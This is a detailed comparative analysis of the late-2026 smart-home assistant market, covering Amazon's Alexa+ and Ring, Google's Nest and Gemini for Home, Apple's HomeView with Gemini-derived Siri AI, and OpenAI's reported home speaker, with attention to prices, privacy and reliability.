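In the summer of 2026, Amazon announced that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping, its shopping assistant, spend over 40% more per order than those who don't, Advanced Television reported. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) puts the figure at 50% by the end of October.

Neither figure shows that Alexa causes the extra spending, because the two groups of customers may already have been different. Suppose some people always spend $80 per order and others always spend $40, whether or not they use Alexa. If the $80 spenders place 80% of Alexa users' orders and 20% of everyone else's, the averages are $72 and $48, so Alexa users spend 50% more per order.

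Orders that involve the assistant could also be larger simply because people are more likely to ask for advice about a television than about batteries. Spending per order doesn't measure how often people buy, either. A customer who combines two $40 orders into one $80 order doubles their spending per order without giving Amazon any more money.

Amazon could measure the effect by withholding the assistant from a random group of customers and comparing their total spending with everyone else's. It doesn't appear to have published such a test. Amazon also hasn't said how many of these orders began with a request to a speaker or display, so the claim provides little information about the Echo.

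Amazon clearly cares whose assistant people shop with. In September it blocked Meta's AI agent Muse from its site. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in October that shopping through outside agents was "still not great", Constantin reported, and that Alexa for Shopping would be the main agent people used to buy from Amazon. Apple would probably need Amazon's cooperation for Siri AI to order from Amazon.

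### What Alexa+ does at home

The older Alexa matched each request to one of a large but fixed set of commands. Alexa+ uses a large language model to interpret each request and select other software to carry it out, such as a lighting control or a taxi service. It can therefore handle vague or complicated requests that don't match any command.

One of Ubrani's examples is a morning routine that plays a favourite playlist and starts the coffee maker. An Alexa+ user can set this up by describing it instead of going through menus in an app. Alexa+ can also explain how to replace a light switch with a smart one, recommend a model and suggest a local electrician. Outside companies including Lyft, Grubhub and TaskRabbit can offer their services through Alexa+. The latest Echos have Omnisense, which detects whether anyone is in the room, so an automation can start without a spoken request.

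Ubrani reported Amazon's claim that Alexa+ users were adopting smart-home features at twice the rate of people with the older Alexa. He thought the assistant's advice explained this. But early Alexa+ users were probably keener on smart homes than the average Echo owner, so some of the difference would have existed anyway.

### Who pays, and how many use it

Alexa+ is free for Prime members in the United States and works on Echo speakers and displays, tablets, a phone app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). In February 2025, Amazon announced that Alexa+ would cost $19.99 a month without Prime, when Prime itself cost $14.99 a month. Customers who wanted the full service had no reason to buy it separately, so the higher price mainly made Prime look like a bargain.

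The Echo Show 8 costs $100 less than HomeView, but a household without Prime that paid $19.99 a month for Alexa+ would spend that difference in five months. Apple charges no separate fee for Siri AI. Most Echo owners who care about Alexa+ probably have Prime already, or would join for the delivery and video.

Amazon has extended Alexa+ to other countries, including Canada and the United Kingdom. It opened early access in Japan on 29 October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Alexa+ is free there during early access and will later cost 3,000 yen a month, or nothing extra for Prime members.

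It is unclear how many people use Alexa+. Amazon (2026) wrote that "hundreds of millions of customers are using the new Alexa experiences", which could include users of its shopping assistant, who numbered over 400 million in a year. Echo owners in the United States can't account for that many. Pew found that 35% of American adults have a smart speaker, which is a little over 90 million people, and not all of them have an Echo. The total must include many people in other countries, or people who use Alexa only on a phone or when shopping on Amazon.

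Amazon also reported that customers talk to the new Alexa two to three times more than before. Some of that increase is probably because people find it more useful. People also tend to ask a conversational assistant more follow-up questions, and they talk to it more when they have to repeat a failed request.

### Missed alarms and coffee that didn't come

Alexa+ had many of the problems that HomeView's first owners later reported with Siri AI. In July 2025 Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* enjoyed talking to it but found it unreliable at basic tasks. For example, it ignored a request to cancel an alarm. That December, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge wrote that Alexa+ could not reliably start her coffee machine, a routine that had worked before she switched. It gave her a different excuse almost every time.

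These failures probably come partly from the design that makes Alexa+ flexible. Its language model writes a new instruction for each request and may word it slightly differently or choose the wrong tool, whereas a system that matches fixed phrases to fixed commands does the same thing every time. Generating an instruction also takes longer than looking up a command, which helps explain why some owners found Alexa+ slower.

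Both accounts are about a year old or more, and Amazon has had time to improve the service. In November 2026, Prospero of Tom's Guide judged Siri on HomeView less capable than Alexa+, but it remains unclear how often Alexa+ still gets a simple request wrong.

### Echo Show 8 or HomeView

Wilmot (2026), in *Is Apple's HomeView better than the Amazon Echo Show 8?*, tested both devices and called the Echo Show 8 HomeView's closest competitor. AppleInsider's *Apple HomeView vs Amazon Echo Show 8*, published in October, compared the same two devices.

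| | Echo Show 8 | HomeView |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $199.99 | $299 |
| Screen | 8.7 inches, widescreen | 7 inches, nearly square |
| Sound | Stereo speakers and a woofer | Speaker in the base of the tabletop version |
| Assistant | Alexa+, included with Prime | Siri AI, with personal context from a recent iPhone or iPad |
| Device support | Alexa, Ring, Matter and Zigbee accessories | Apple Home and Matter accessories |
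| Advertising | Promotions on the home screen | None that the main reviews complained of |
| Microphone and camera | Physical off button | Software control only |

Tom's Guide's *I tested Amazon’s new Echo Show 8 with Alexa+* gives the Echo's screen measurement and describes narrower borders and a sleeker body than the previous model's. The difference in screen size matters most for video. If HomeView's screen is as square as its case, a widescreen film would be about one and a half times as wide on the Echo. The Echo also has a wider choice of streaming apps, so it is the better display for video. The choice is less clear for music, because Prospero liked HomeView's sound.

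The Echo suits households with both iPhones and Android phones, since the Alexa app runs on both and the display works without a phone nearby. Unlike HomeView at launch, Alexa also lets people unlock many smart locks by voice, usually after they say a PIN, and has done so for years.

Advertising is the most common complaint about the Echo Show. Bhutani (2026), in *I've been a smart home user for 10 years*, wrote that Amazon effectively used so much of the screen as a "digital billboard" that the range had become hard to recommend. Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo Hub vs. Echo Show 8* likewise found that home controls often gave way to "ad bloat" and viewing suggestions. For controlling a home, Tom's Guide preferred the Echo Hub, a wall-mounted Amazon panel that puts controls and camera feeds first. The ads annoy people partly because they appear even when someone is just checking the time in the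 kitchen, whereas shoppers expect promotions in Amazon's app.

In March 2025, Amazon removed a setting that let users of a few Echo models keep voice recordings off its servers. It said that generative AI features needed the cloud's processing power, and that customers could still choose not to have their recordings saved. Apple's promise not to keep data on its AI servers is stronger, but the Echo's physical button offers more certainty that the device isn't listening.

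### A year with a Ring doorbell

Ring's prices range widely, and a basic battery-powered doorbell is much simpler than LG's. The figures below are US list prices, and those for Amazon and for Apple's video storage are from 2025.

| | Amazon | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Video doorbell | $99.99 (Ring Battery Doorbell) | $249.95 (LG) |
| Thermostat | $79.99 (Amazon Smart Thermostat) | $199.95 (LG or Schneider) |
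| A year of video, one camera | $49.99 (Ring Home Basic) | about $12 (iCloud+) |
| First-year total | about $230 | about $462 |

Ring's video subscription costs about $38 a year more than Apple's, so a Ring doorbell would remain cheaper overall than LG's for almost four years, or for seven years with the thermostats included. Ring's top wired doorbell, which records a sharper picture in 4K, cost $249.99 in 2025, so with the subscription it was more expensive than LG's from the start.

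Households with several cameras paid $99.99 a year for Ring's next plan, or $199.99 for the one with AI descriptions and search. Apple charged about $36 a year for up to five cameras. For the higher price, Ring's American subscribers can keep recordings for up to 180 days, compared with ten on Apple's service. Without a subscription, Ring owners can watch live video but can't review earlier footage.

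### Police, lost dogs and familiar faces

Ring already had a poor record on privacy. In 2023 it agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case over employees' and contractors' access to customers' private videos. The disputes since 2025 have mainly been about the people its cameras film.

Ring stopped letting police ask for footage through its Neighbors app in 2024, but brought such requests back in 2025 through a partnership with Axon, a police-technology company. Ring said owners could decline and police wouldn't know who had declined. It also announced a partnership with Flock Safety, whose cameras read licence plates for police forces across the country.

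Public anger grew after Ring advertised Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for a lost dog in footage from neighbours' outdoor cameras, during the Super Bowl in February 2026. Critics feared that the camera network could also find people. Ring replied that the feature didn't process human biometrics and that each owner decided whether to share a clip. Within days, Ring and Flock cancelled their plans, saying that the work would take more time and resources than expected. They added that the connection had never gone live and that Ring had sent Flock no customer videos.

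The current lawsuit concerns Familiar Faces, a Ring feature that can send owners alerts such as "Dad is at the door". The software turns a face into a set of measurements and compares them with those of people the owner has named. To tell that a visitor is a stranger, it must first measure the visitor's face, even though only the owner has chosen to use the feature.

Hale (2026), in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*, reported that Familiar Faces can save the biometrics of anyone who comes into view. A proposed class action filed in June 2026 on behalf of a Virginia resident objects to this. Couriers are especially exposed because they visit so many homes. Amazon says its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, as quoted in SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026).

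Amazon had earlier said that it encrypts face data, doesn't share it and deletes unidentified faces after 30 days, according to Ferra.ru's *На Amazon подали в суд за распознавание лиц в дверных звонках Ring* (2026). These measures limit what can happen to the data but don't resolve the complaint about consent. A courier who visits the same house every week could still have their face on file there most of the time.

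In September, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Ring had processed their faces, and couldn't use general state laws to create biometric claims that legislators hadn't authorised, according to *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026). The first argument is hard for the plaintiffs to answer, since a passer-by can't know what a stranger's doorbell has stored. The second may be stronger, because few states have a law like Illinois's, which requires companies to get consent before collecting face data. SmarterArticles reports that Amazon has switched Familiar Faces off in Illinois.

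Apple's new cameras also recognise familiar faces, so the same objection could apply to Apple. Apple has a stronger position on stored video because it encrypts recordings end to end by default, while Ring makes this optional and disables features such as AI video search for owners who turn encryption on.

### Amazon's October

Amazon released a series of products around Apple's announcement. On 8 October, five days before the announcement, it introduced three aluminium tablets with Alexa+ built in, starting at $229. *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) describes a personalised home screen, hands-free conversations and access to Google's app store, which gives the tablets far more apps than HomeView has. They also run Amazon's newest assistant at a low price, whereas Apple's standard iPad can't run Siri AI.

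Bee, Amazon's brand for AI that remembers conversations, introduced two devices two days after Apple's event. One is a wearable and the other attaches magnetically to a phone. According to Amazon (2026), both produce summaries and to-do lists that Alexa+ can read aloud on request, and Bee deletes the audio after processing it.

The main home products followed on 28 October. The new Echo Dot is the first with a built-in smart-home hub, so it gives a household both a speaker and a hub for a third of HomeView's price. A $249.99 version of the Echo Studio, Amazon's best-sounding speaker, has a camera but no screen. It can explain the rules of a board game someone holds up, or recognise a cereal box and help the user reorder the cereal. Amazon also announced a bedside clock with hundreds of faces and a photo frame with Alexa.

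Of these products, the Echo Show 16 is the nearest equivalent to HomeView. It has a 16-inch screen, a home screen that owners can restyle, and Fire TV, Amazon's system for streaming video. But Rao (2026) reported in *Amazon's new Echo Show 16 is a smart display and Fire TV* that it might not be available until the second half of December, too late for much of the Christmas shopping season.

Amazon must have started developing all of these well before 13 October, and it usually announces devices in the autumn, so the timing is weak evidence of a response to Apple. Amazon also does not appear to have cut the Echo Show 8's list price in response to HomeView, and it had little reason to, since its display was already $100 cheaper.

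## Google: Nest, Gemini for Home and its part in Siri

Google's smart display, the Nest Hub, dates from 2021 and costs $99.99, half as much as Amazon's Echo Show 8 and a third as much as HomeView. Google has recently put more work into its assistant, Gemini for Home, which runs on its Gemini AI models. Apple also used Gemini technology to build Siri AI, so Google both competes with HomeView and supplies technology for it.

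### An old display and a new speaker

Google released its first display in 2018 as the Google Home Hub and later renamed it the Nest Hub. The Nest Hub Max followed a year later with a 10-inch screen and a camera, and the second-generation Nest Hub arrived in 2021, according to TechRadar's *A new Google Nest Hub is finally coming*. On the day Apple unveiled HomeView, Schoon (2026) asked in *Hey Google, where is the next Nest Hub?* why Google had gone half a decade without releasing another.

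In between, Google tried a different kind of device, the Pixel Tablet, which cost $499 with a speaker dock that turned it into a home display. Siddiqui (2026), in *Apple reveals its Nest Hub rival*, thought it often felt compromised as both a tablet and a hub, and called Google's display strategy "fractured".

Google probably has a new smart display on the way. In autumn 2025 Anish Kattukaran, who leads product development for Google Home, told reporters that Google was "definitely committed to smart displays", as Android Authority reported, and promised news soon. The following July, Wilmot (2026) described a leaked model in *Google smart home hub leak reveals larger screen and built-in camera*. Google does not appear to have announced it by early December 2026, more than a year after Kattukaran's remarks.

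Google announced the newer Google Home Speaker on 1 October 2025 for release the following spring, but put it on sale slightly late, on 25 June 2026, at $99.99. It was the company's first standalone smart speaker since the Nest Audio of September 2020, according to The Gadgeteer's *Google Home Speaker Review*. Droid Life (2026) lists three microphones, a switch that mutes them and a radio that connects Thread accessories to the home network. Like Amazon's latest Echo Dot, it combines a speaker and a hub for about $100.

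Google also makes Nest cameras, doorbells and thermostats. It released new cameras and a doorbell in 2025. It also announced a cheaper camera and doorbell, sold under Walmart's onn brand and controlled from the Google Home app. Jitesh Ubrani of IDC wrote in Android Central that the Walmart partnership would help Google compete with Blink, Amazon's budget camera brand, and introduce more shoppers to Google's system.

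### Nest Hub or HomeView

| | Nest Hub | HomeView |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $99.99 | $299 |
| On sale since | 2021 | November 2026 |
| Screen | 7 inches | 7 inches |
| Camera | None | Yes, with face recognition |
| Assistant | Gemini for Home | Siri AI |
| Phone for setup | Android or iPhone | iPhone |
| Device support | Google Home and Matter accessories | Apple Home and Matter accessories |

Google deliberately left the camera out of the Nest Hub. Google's *Meet the new Nest Hub* (2021) explains that people felt comfortable with a camera-free display beside the bed, where it can track their sleep by detecting movement, coughing and snoring. Without a camera, the Nest Hub can't make video calls or bring up someone's personal screen when they walk past. The Nest Hub Max, which launched at $229, could do both. Google therefore had a version of HomeView's most prominent feature in 2019, but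 did not keep the product up to date.

The Nest Hub has aged better as a home controller than as a screen. Google (2021) built in a Thread radio for a connection standard then in development, which became Matter, so the five-year-old display can control accessories that came out this year. Google also advertised Netflix, YouTube and Disney+ on it, while reviewers found that HomeView had few streaming apps. But Jason Snell found his Google display slow and disliked its screen.

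A household that mainly wants timers, recipes and light switches would find it hard to justify paying $199 more for HomeView's advantages. Google may replace the Nest Hub within months, which is a stronger reason not to buy one now.

### From Google Assistant to Gemini for Home

Gemini for Home replaces Google Assistant, which often needed people to phrase requests in a particular way. *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) gives examples of what Google says has changed. People can turn off every light except the bedside lamp, ask for dimmer lights, music and a 20-minute timer in one sentence, or correct themselves halfway through a request. They can also ask what the weather will be like at their team's next baseball game, which requires the assistant to look up the game's date and stadium, then the forecast for that place and time.

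Google opened early access to Gemini for Home in the United States on 28 October 2025. Households that switched to Gemini could not go back to the old assistant. The AI features for the new cameras started in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia, and Google planned to extend them to other regions in early 2026.

Google's servers do most of the processing, so old devices can run the new assistant. 9to5Google reported that all three Nest displays were still receiving support and would get Gemini. *Your old Google Home device is getting Gemini Live* (Morgan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google extended Gemini Live, a mode for open-ended conversation, to its first-generation speakers and displays. Apple has so far done less for its existing customers, and one HomePod owner still had the older Siri in mid-November. Google loses some hardware sales with its approach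 because, as Ubrani pointed out, people have less reason to buy new devices when the best features reach the ones they already own.

Ordinary requests and follow-up questions are free. The Google Home Premium subscription adds Gemini Live, spoken searches of camera recordings ("did Rover go on the couch today?") and summaries of what happened while everyone was out. Google valued six free months of the subscription at $60, or $10 a month. In 2025 the camera searches and summaries required a more expensive plan at $20 a month.

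### A year of repairs

Google has updated the assistant repeatedly. In June 2026 it improved weather forecasts and news and made responses faster, according to *Your Google smart display is finally learning* (Bonggolto, 2026). In August it improved Spotify, lighting and the broadcast feature that sends messages between rooms, but *Google upgrades Gemini for Home with better Spotify, lighting and broadcast controls* (Morgan, 2026) reported that people still weren't happy. In early November it made responses smoother and improved Matter support, according to *Google Home's new updates include smoother Gemini responses, Nest Cam improvements* (Morgan, 2026). At the end of that month it fixed what *Google's latest round of updates just made Gemini easier to talk to* (Morgan, 2026) called a big problem with the Home Speaker.

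Ten months after early access began, Google was still working on music and lights, which are among the main reasons people own these speakers. This suggests the frequent updates were more than routine maintenance, though they could have been only that.

The camera descriptions could also misidentify what was in the video. When Ryan Whitwam of Ars Technica tried them in late 2025, the system reported that a deer had entered the family room, when it was actually a dog. A language model that describes video produces the most plausible sentence for what the camera picked up, and its wrong descriptions sound as confident as its right ones. That makes the feature risky for anyone who relies on a summary instead of watching the clip.

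Gemini still did better than Siri in the Tom's Guide comparison, which also included Alexa+. Nobody appears to have published how often each assistant fails at timers, music and lights, which would be more useful to buyers than results on film trivia.

*Google sees Apple coming and is bringing new features to your Home* (Hall, 2026) connected another set of Google updates, on 15 October, with the HomeView announcement two days earlier. Like Amazon with its October products, Google must have started work on them well before Apple's event.

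### A doorbell, a thermostat and a year of video

At 2025 list prices, the wired Nest Doorbell cost $179.99, the basic Nest Thermostat $129.99 and a year of Google Home Premium $100. The first-year total was about $410, compared with about $230 for Amazon's basic set and $462 for Apple's.

The Google set is cheaper than the Apple set at first, but its video plan costs about $88 a year more. By the end of the second year, the Google set has cost about $510 and the Apple set about $474. With the doorbell alone, Apple is cheaper from the first year, at $262 against $280. If the household also needs a display, the Google set with a Nest Hub stays cheaper than the Apple set with a HomeView for three years.

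Google's subscription covers every camera in the home, keeps clips for 30 days instead of Apple's ten, and includes Gemini Live. The onn doorbell cost about $50 in 2025, so the first year with video costs about $150, the same as Ring's basic battery doorbell with its cheapest plan.

### What Apple built with Gemini

Apple tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic before choosing Google, according to TechBriefly (2026). On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration. They said in a joint statement that the next Apple Foundation Models, the AI models behind Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026).

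By June Apple was distancing Siri further from Google. It described the finished models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told journalists that Google Assistant's share of Siri AI was "zero", according to the German report *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*. Apple said Siri AI also doesn't use the Gemini app, Google Search or the systems that run Gemini for Google's own customers. In *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, Lovejoy (2026) blamed some of the confusion on Google, which uses the name Gemini for both its models and its assistant.

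The two descriptions are compatible if Apple used distillation, in which engineers train a model, usually a smaller one, to give answers similar to those a large AI model gave to a great many prompts. The new model acquires much of the original's ability and then runs without it. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Apple distilled its models from Gemini. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* similarly describes Apple models trained on proprietary data and then refined with data from Google's most advanced models.

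If that is right, Google has no technical way to switch off the models already on people's iPhones. Losing Google's help would hurt Apple later, when it needed to improve those models.

### Where the models run

Apple lists five models. Their size depends on the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Models with more parameters are generally more capable but need more memory.

| Model | Where it runs | Main uses |
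|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, 3 billion parameters | Apple devices | Basic requests |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, 20 billion parameters | Apple's most capable devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning, tasks that use several tools |

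Turning off a lamp with HomeView should therefore never involve Google's data centres, though finding a free evening, choosing a restaurant and drafting an invitation might. *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that neither chief executive John Ternus nor the finance chief said on Apple's November earnings call how much of Siri AI's work runs on Google's infrastructure. Ternus said that Siri AI mostly responds to single requests today and that its design leaves room for more. The more it takes on long tasks across several apps, the more Apple is likely to need the model that runs at Google.

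In Apple's own tests, graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answers to those of the 2025 server model on 64.7% of prompts and preferred the older model's on 8.7%. AFM 3 Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10%. Apple compared its models only with each other, so the results don't show whether Siri AI is as good as Gemini for Home. They suggest that Apple could still answer most everyday questions well without Google Cloud.

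### What Google can see

The models in Google's data centres run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests on servers. An Apple device checks cryptographic proof that the server is running software Apple has approved before sending it an encrypted request. The server decrypts the request in an isolated part of the machine, where the processor keeps the memory encrypted, so Google's staff and other programs on the machine should see only scrambled data. The server then returns the answer and deletes the request.

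Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* adds that Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system and publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe the same protections from Google's side in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*.

Google presumably still knows how much traffic its machines handle. It also has physical access to them, which matters because in October 2025 university researchers extracted secret keys from this kind of protected server by attaching a device to its memory. Apple says it doesn't rely on the processor's protection alone, and for the most sensitive parts it requires checks from at least two independent manufacturers. In June it was still phasing in the full set of protections. Google would have to tamper with the servers to read what a family asks HomeView, and would risk a large customer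 and its cloud business if caught. Apple's privacy claim is credible, though it depends partly on Google not doing this.

By contrast, Google processes a question to a Nest Hub as the provider of the service, and the user's account settings determine what Google keeps. When a family chooses HomeView instead, Google doesn't get that information, even if one of its data centres produces the answer.

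### A billion dollars in one direction

Apple and Google have not published the terms of their agreement. In November 2025, before they confirmed it, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that Apple would pay about that amount for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The *Financial Times* described the deal as a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence, according to *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. A licence might bring Google a fixed fee, while a cloud contract could bring in more as people use Siri AI more. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, said Apple was "not releasing the details", 9to5Mac reported. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google was Apple's "preferred cloud provider".

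The reported $1 billion is small for both companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Pichai in *Q4 earnings call*, so the sum is less than 0.25% of its revenue.

Much more money has gone from Google to Apple. Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in Safari, and court documents put the payment at about $20 billion for 2022. AppleInsider's *Google's AI search monetization failure is costing Apple revenue* (2026) reports that this arrangement has become less lucrative for Apple as people change how they search. Siri AI could reduce this revenue further, because when someone asks HomeView a question instead of typing it into Safari, Google has no search advertising to sell and Apple gets no share of the proceeds.

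### Competing with a supplier

In June, shortly after Apple introduced Siri AI, the columnist Parmy Olson argued in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (2026) that Apple risked relying too heavily on a competitor and giving it leverage. Google could raise its price when the contract ends, or reserve its newest models for its own assistant for a few months.

Apple has some protection. TechBriefly's source said the agreement isn't exclusive, and Reuters' *Apple to use Google's AI model to run new Siri* cites Bloomberg's report that Apple saw Gemini as a stopgap until its own systems were ready. Replacing Gemini could still be difficult. When Apple replaced Google's maps on the iPhone with its own in 2012, the first version was so poor that Cook apologised.

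For now, the shared technology probably matters less to competition in the home than it seems. Google has full control of Gemini and still spent 2026 fixing how it handles lights and music. HomeView's worst reported faults involved timers, downloads and the connection to the iPhone, which are Apple's responsibility and wouldn't be fixed by a better model from Google. A better model also wouldn't give a Nest Hub access to someone's iMessages or make a HomeView useful to a family with Android phones. Ubrani considered Google's close ties to Android, Search and watches its main strength, and Apple has a similar advantage with people who own iPhones.

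Apple can therefore beat Google in the home, at least among iPhone owners, with an assistant that Google helped to build. Staying ahead on the assistant's intelligence alone would be much harder, since Google can add each improvement in Gemini to its own products without anyone's permission.

Google would not lose much if HomeView did well. If HomeView took sales from its rivals in proportion to their shares in Parks Associates' August figures, at most 22% of those sales would come from Google and all the smaller makers combined, and the rest would come from Amazon. Google would lose some cheap hardware sales, some $100-a-year Home Premium subscriptions and a place in those buyers' kitchens, but it would still collect Apple's payments. It would need 10 million Home Premium subscribers to match the $1 billion that Apple reportedly pays.

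## OpenAI's planned home device

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it was buying io Products, a hardware start-up co-founded by Apple's former design chief, Jony Ive. Techopedia's *OpenAI’s Portable AI Speaker Could Change the Smart Home* gives the price as $6.5 billion. OpenAI had not shown a home product by early December 2026, but unnamed sources describe a portable speaker with a camera, moving parts and no screen. Apple has reason to worry about the speaker because hundreds of millions of people already use OpenAI's ChatGPT. But OpenAI has no doorbells or locks to go with a speaker, and it doesn't control the phones its customers carry.

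### What OpenAI has said

Ive and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the purchase in a video that promised something new without showing it. Lovejoy (2025), in *The io device is mysterious and important*, called the video a strong candidate for the most frustrating of the year. In November 2025, Altman compared the device's importance to the iPhone's and promised "peace and calm", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s first device is iPhone-level* (2025).

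In January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said at Davos that the company was on track to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He did not promise it would go on sale by then, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI计划2026年下半年发布首款硬件产品* (2026), a Chinese account of an Axios report. In July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Joanna Stern that the company was working on a "family of devices". Gangwar (2026), in *Not just one*, noted that Brockman described them as "coming soon" but gave no date.

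OpenAI has released one piece of hardware, the Codex Micro, a small pad of programmable keys for programmers. Constantin (2026) reported on it in July in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. None of the public statements cited here confirms that OpenAI's first home device is a speaker.

### A doughnut the size of a hockey puck

Details of the device come mainly from The Information and Bloomberg, which both relied on unnamed sources. In February 2026, The Information described a speaker with a camera and face recognition, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). The speaker would learn about its users and their surroundings and let them buy things. OpenAI was also developing a lamp and considering glasses. More than 200 people were working on the devices, according to Tom's Guide's *Forget the HomePod*.

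Bloomberg reported on 14 July that the device would have a battery and moving parts. In August it described the device as doughnut-shaped and about as big as a hockey puck, which Android Authority said was small enough to carry around the house in one hand. A puck is three inches across and one inch thick, so a device that size would have less room for a loudspeaker than even the HomePod mini, and it probably won't compete with the HomePod on sound.

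In the newest report, dated 6 December, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg wrote that the device is built around ChatGPT Dots, OpenAI's personal agent, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首款AI硬件曝光* (2026). Dots adds a personality to ChatGPT's existing ability to operate a computer. With the user's permission, it can read their email and calendar, and it can shop for them if they let ChatGPT Wallet manage their money. Webrazzi's *OpenAI'ın geliştirdiği yeni cihaz, yapay zeka ajanı Dots'u merkeze alabilir* (2026) also reports an expected release in 2027.

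| Reported in | Reported by | Price | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The Information | $200 to $300 | February 2027 at the earliest |
| July 2026 | MacRumors | $200 to $300 | Early 2027 |
| August 2026 | Bloomberg | Over $300 | 2027 |
| December 2026 | Bloomberg | Not given | 2027 |

MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI originally aimed to release the speaker in 2026. Telecompaper's *OpenAI prepares 'donut' size AI speaker for launch in 2027*, which cites Bloomberg, gives the higher price. If that price is right, the speaker will cost slightly more than a HomeView and at least three times as much as Amazon's new Echo Dot.

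The manufacturer is less certain. *OpenAI to Launch Smart Speaker with Camera in 2027* (2026), a summary of The Information's reporting, names Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones.

### Would it control locks and thermostats?

OpenAI's planned speaker will probably control smart-home devices. MacRumors reported that it will control accessories, play media and respond to messages, using OpenAI's GPT-Live for conversation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also reported that it would help control appliances. Neither account specifies locks or thermostats, and the connection standard is unknown.

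Matter is the obvious choice because OpenAI makes no accessories and could use it to control thousands made by other companies. It would also let a family try the speaker without giving up Apple Home. For example, the owner of a Matter lock can get a new pairing code from the Home app and enter it in another company's app, and the lock then accepts commands from both apps. OpenAI could instead link ChatGPT to each manufacturer's servers, but it would need a separate arrangement with each one.

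A portable speaker is an awkward home hub because automations would stop working if its battery ran out. OpenAI could put the hub in a charging base or leave automations to a hub the household already owns. With an existing hub, the speaker would be another way to control a home that still runs on Apple's, Amazon's or Google's platform.

Controlling lights reliably would be new to OpenAI too. Amazon and Google have years of experience with household commands, but both had trouble with coffee machines, music and lights after they moved to large language models. ChatGPT's skill in conversation is therefore poor evidence that it would control household devices reliably.

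### ChatGPT's head start

Altman said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If 1% of them bought a speaker, OpenAI would sell 8 million, about three times the number of HomePods Apple shipped in the last quarter of 2019. But 1% may be optimistic, because most of these users don't pay for ChatGPT and many live in countries where $300 is a lot of money.

If OpenAI connects the speaker to users' ChatGPT accounts, it could also draw on their past conversations from the start, such as two years of questions about recipes, homework and a bad knee. Siri AI has personal context from the iPhone, but many people have had little reason to tell Siri much about themselves.

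Dots may also be better suited to long tasks than Siri AI, which still mostly handles single requests. An agent that can operate a computer could in principle check the family calendar, compare three plumbers and book one. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a test of the speaker, so it is unclear how well it handles such tasks or how often it makes expensive mistakes.

OpenAI could sell to people Apple has left out. HomeView requires an iPhone for setup, but ChatGPT runs on both iPhones and Android phones, so a speaker built on it would probably suit families that use both. HomeView also isn't available in the European Union. OpenAI hasn't said where it will sell its device, but the EU would be an attractive place to start.

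But people can already talk to ChatGPT on their phones, so the speaker has to offer something more. Fried raised the same objection to HomeView, which at least adds a screen that everyone in the kitchen can see. OpenAI's device would add a camera, hands-free use and a body that moves. Its designers reportedly want it to feel like a companion, which might make people fond of it, though the appeal might wear off quickly.

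Wallace (2026), in *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater*, thought the speaker threatened Amazon more than the iPhone. That is plausible because most people who use a screenless speaker have an Echo. But the price suggests a greater threat to Apple, since many Echo owners bought the cheapest model, and Apple hopes to sell the HomeView to people willing to spend over $300 on a home assistant. Shoppers with $300 may well compare the speaker with Apple's HomePod, although OpenAI reportedly doesn't consider the two comparable.

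### Starting without a phone or a shop

The lack of accessories is probably the easiest gap for OpenAI to fill. Apple had no doorbell or lock of its own design until October 2026 either, and many speaker owners never connect anything. But without accessories, OpenAI would miss sales that start with a practical need. A family worried about parcel theft can buy a Ring doorbell and then an Echo Show to go with it, while OpenAI has to persuade people to want the speaker itself.

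Apple can demonstrate HomeView in its stores, and Amazon can promote an Echo to everyone who visits its site. OpenAI can advertise to ChatGPT's many users, but it would need other retailers to reach people who want to see the device before buying it. Amazon could be an uncomfortable partner, since it blocked Meta's shopping agent in September and could also block purchases through Dots.

The phone matters more because ChatGPT on an iPhone can't search a user's iMessages as Siri AI can. Apple doesn't let outside apps read them, which would affect families that make plans by text message. Email and online calendars are easier to reach because users can give Dots direct access to those accounts.

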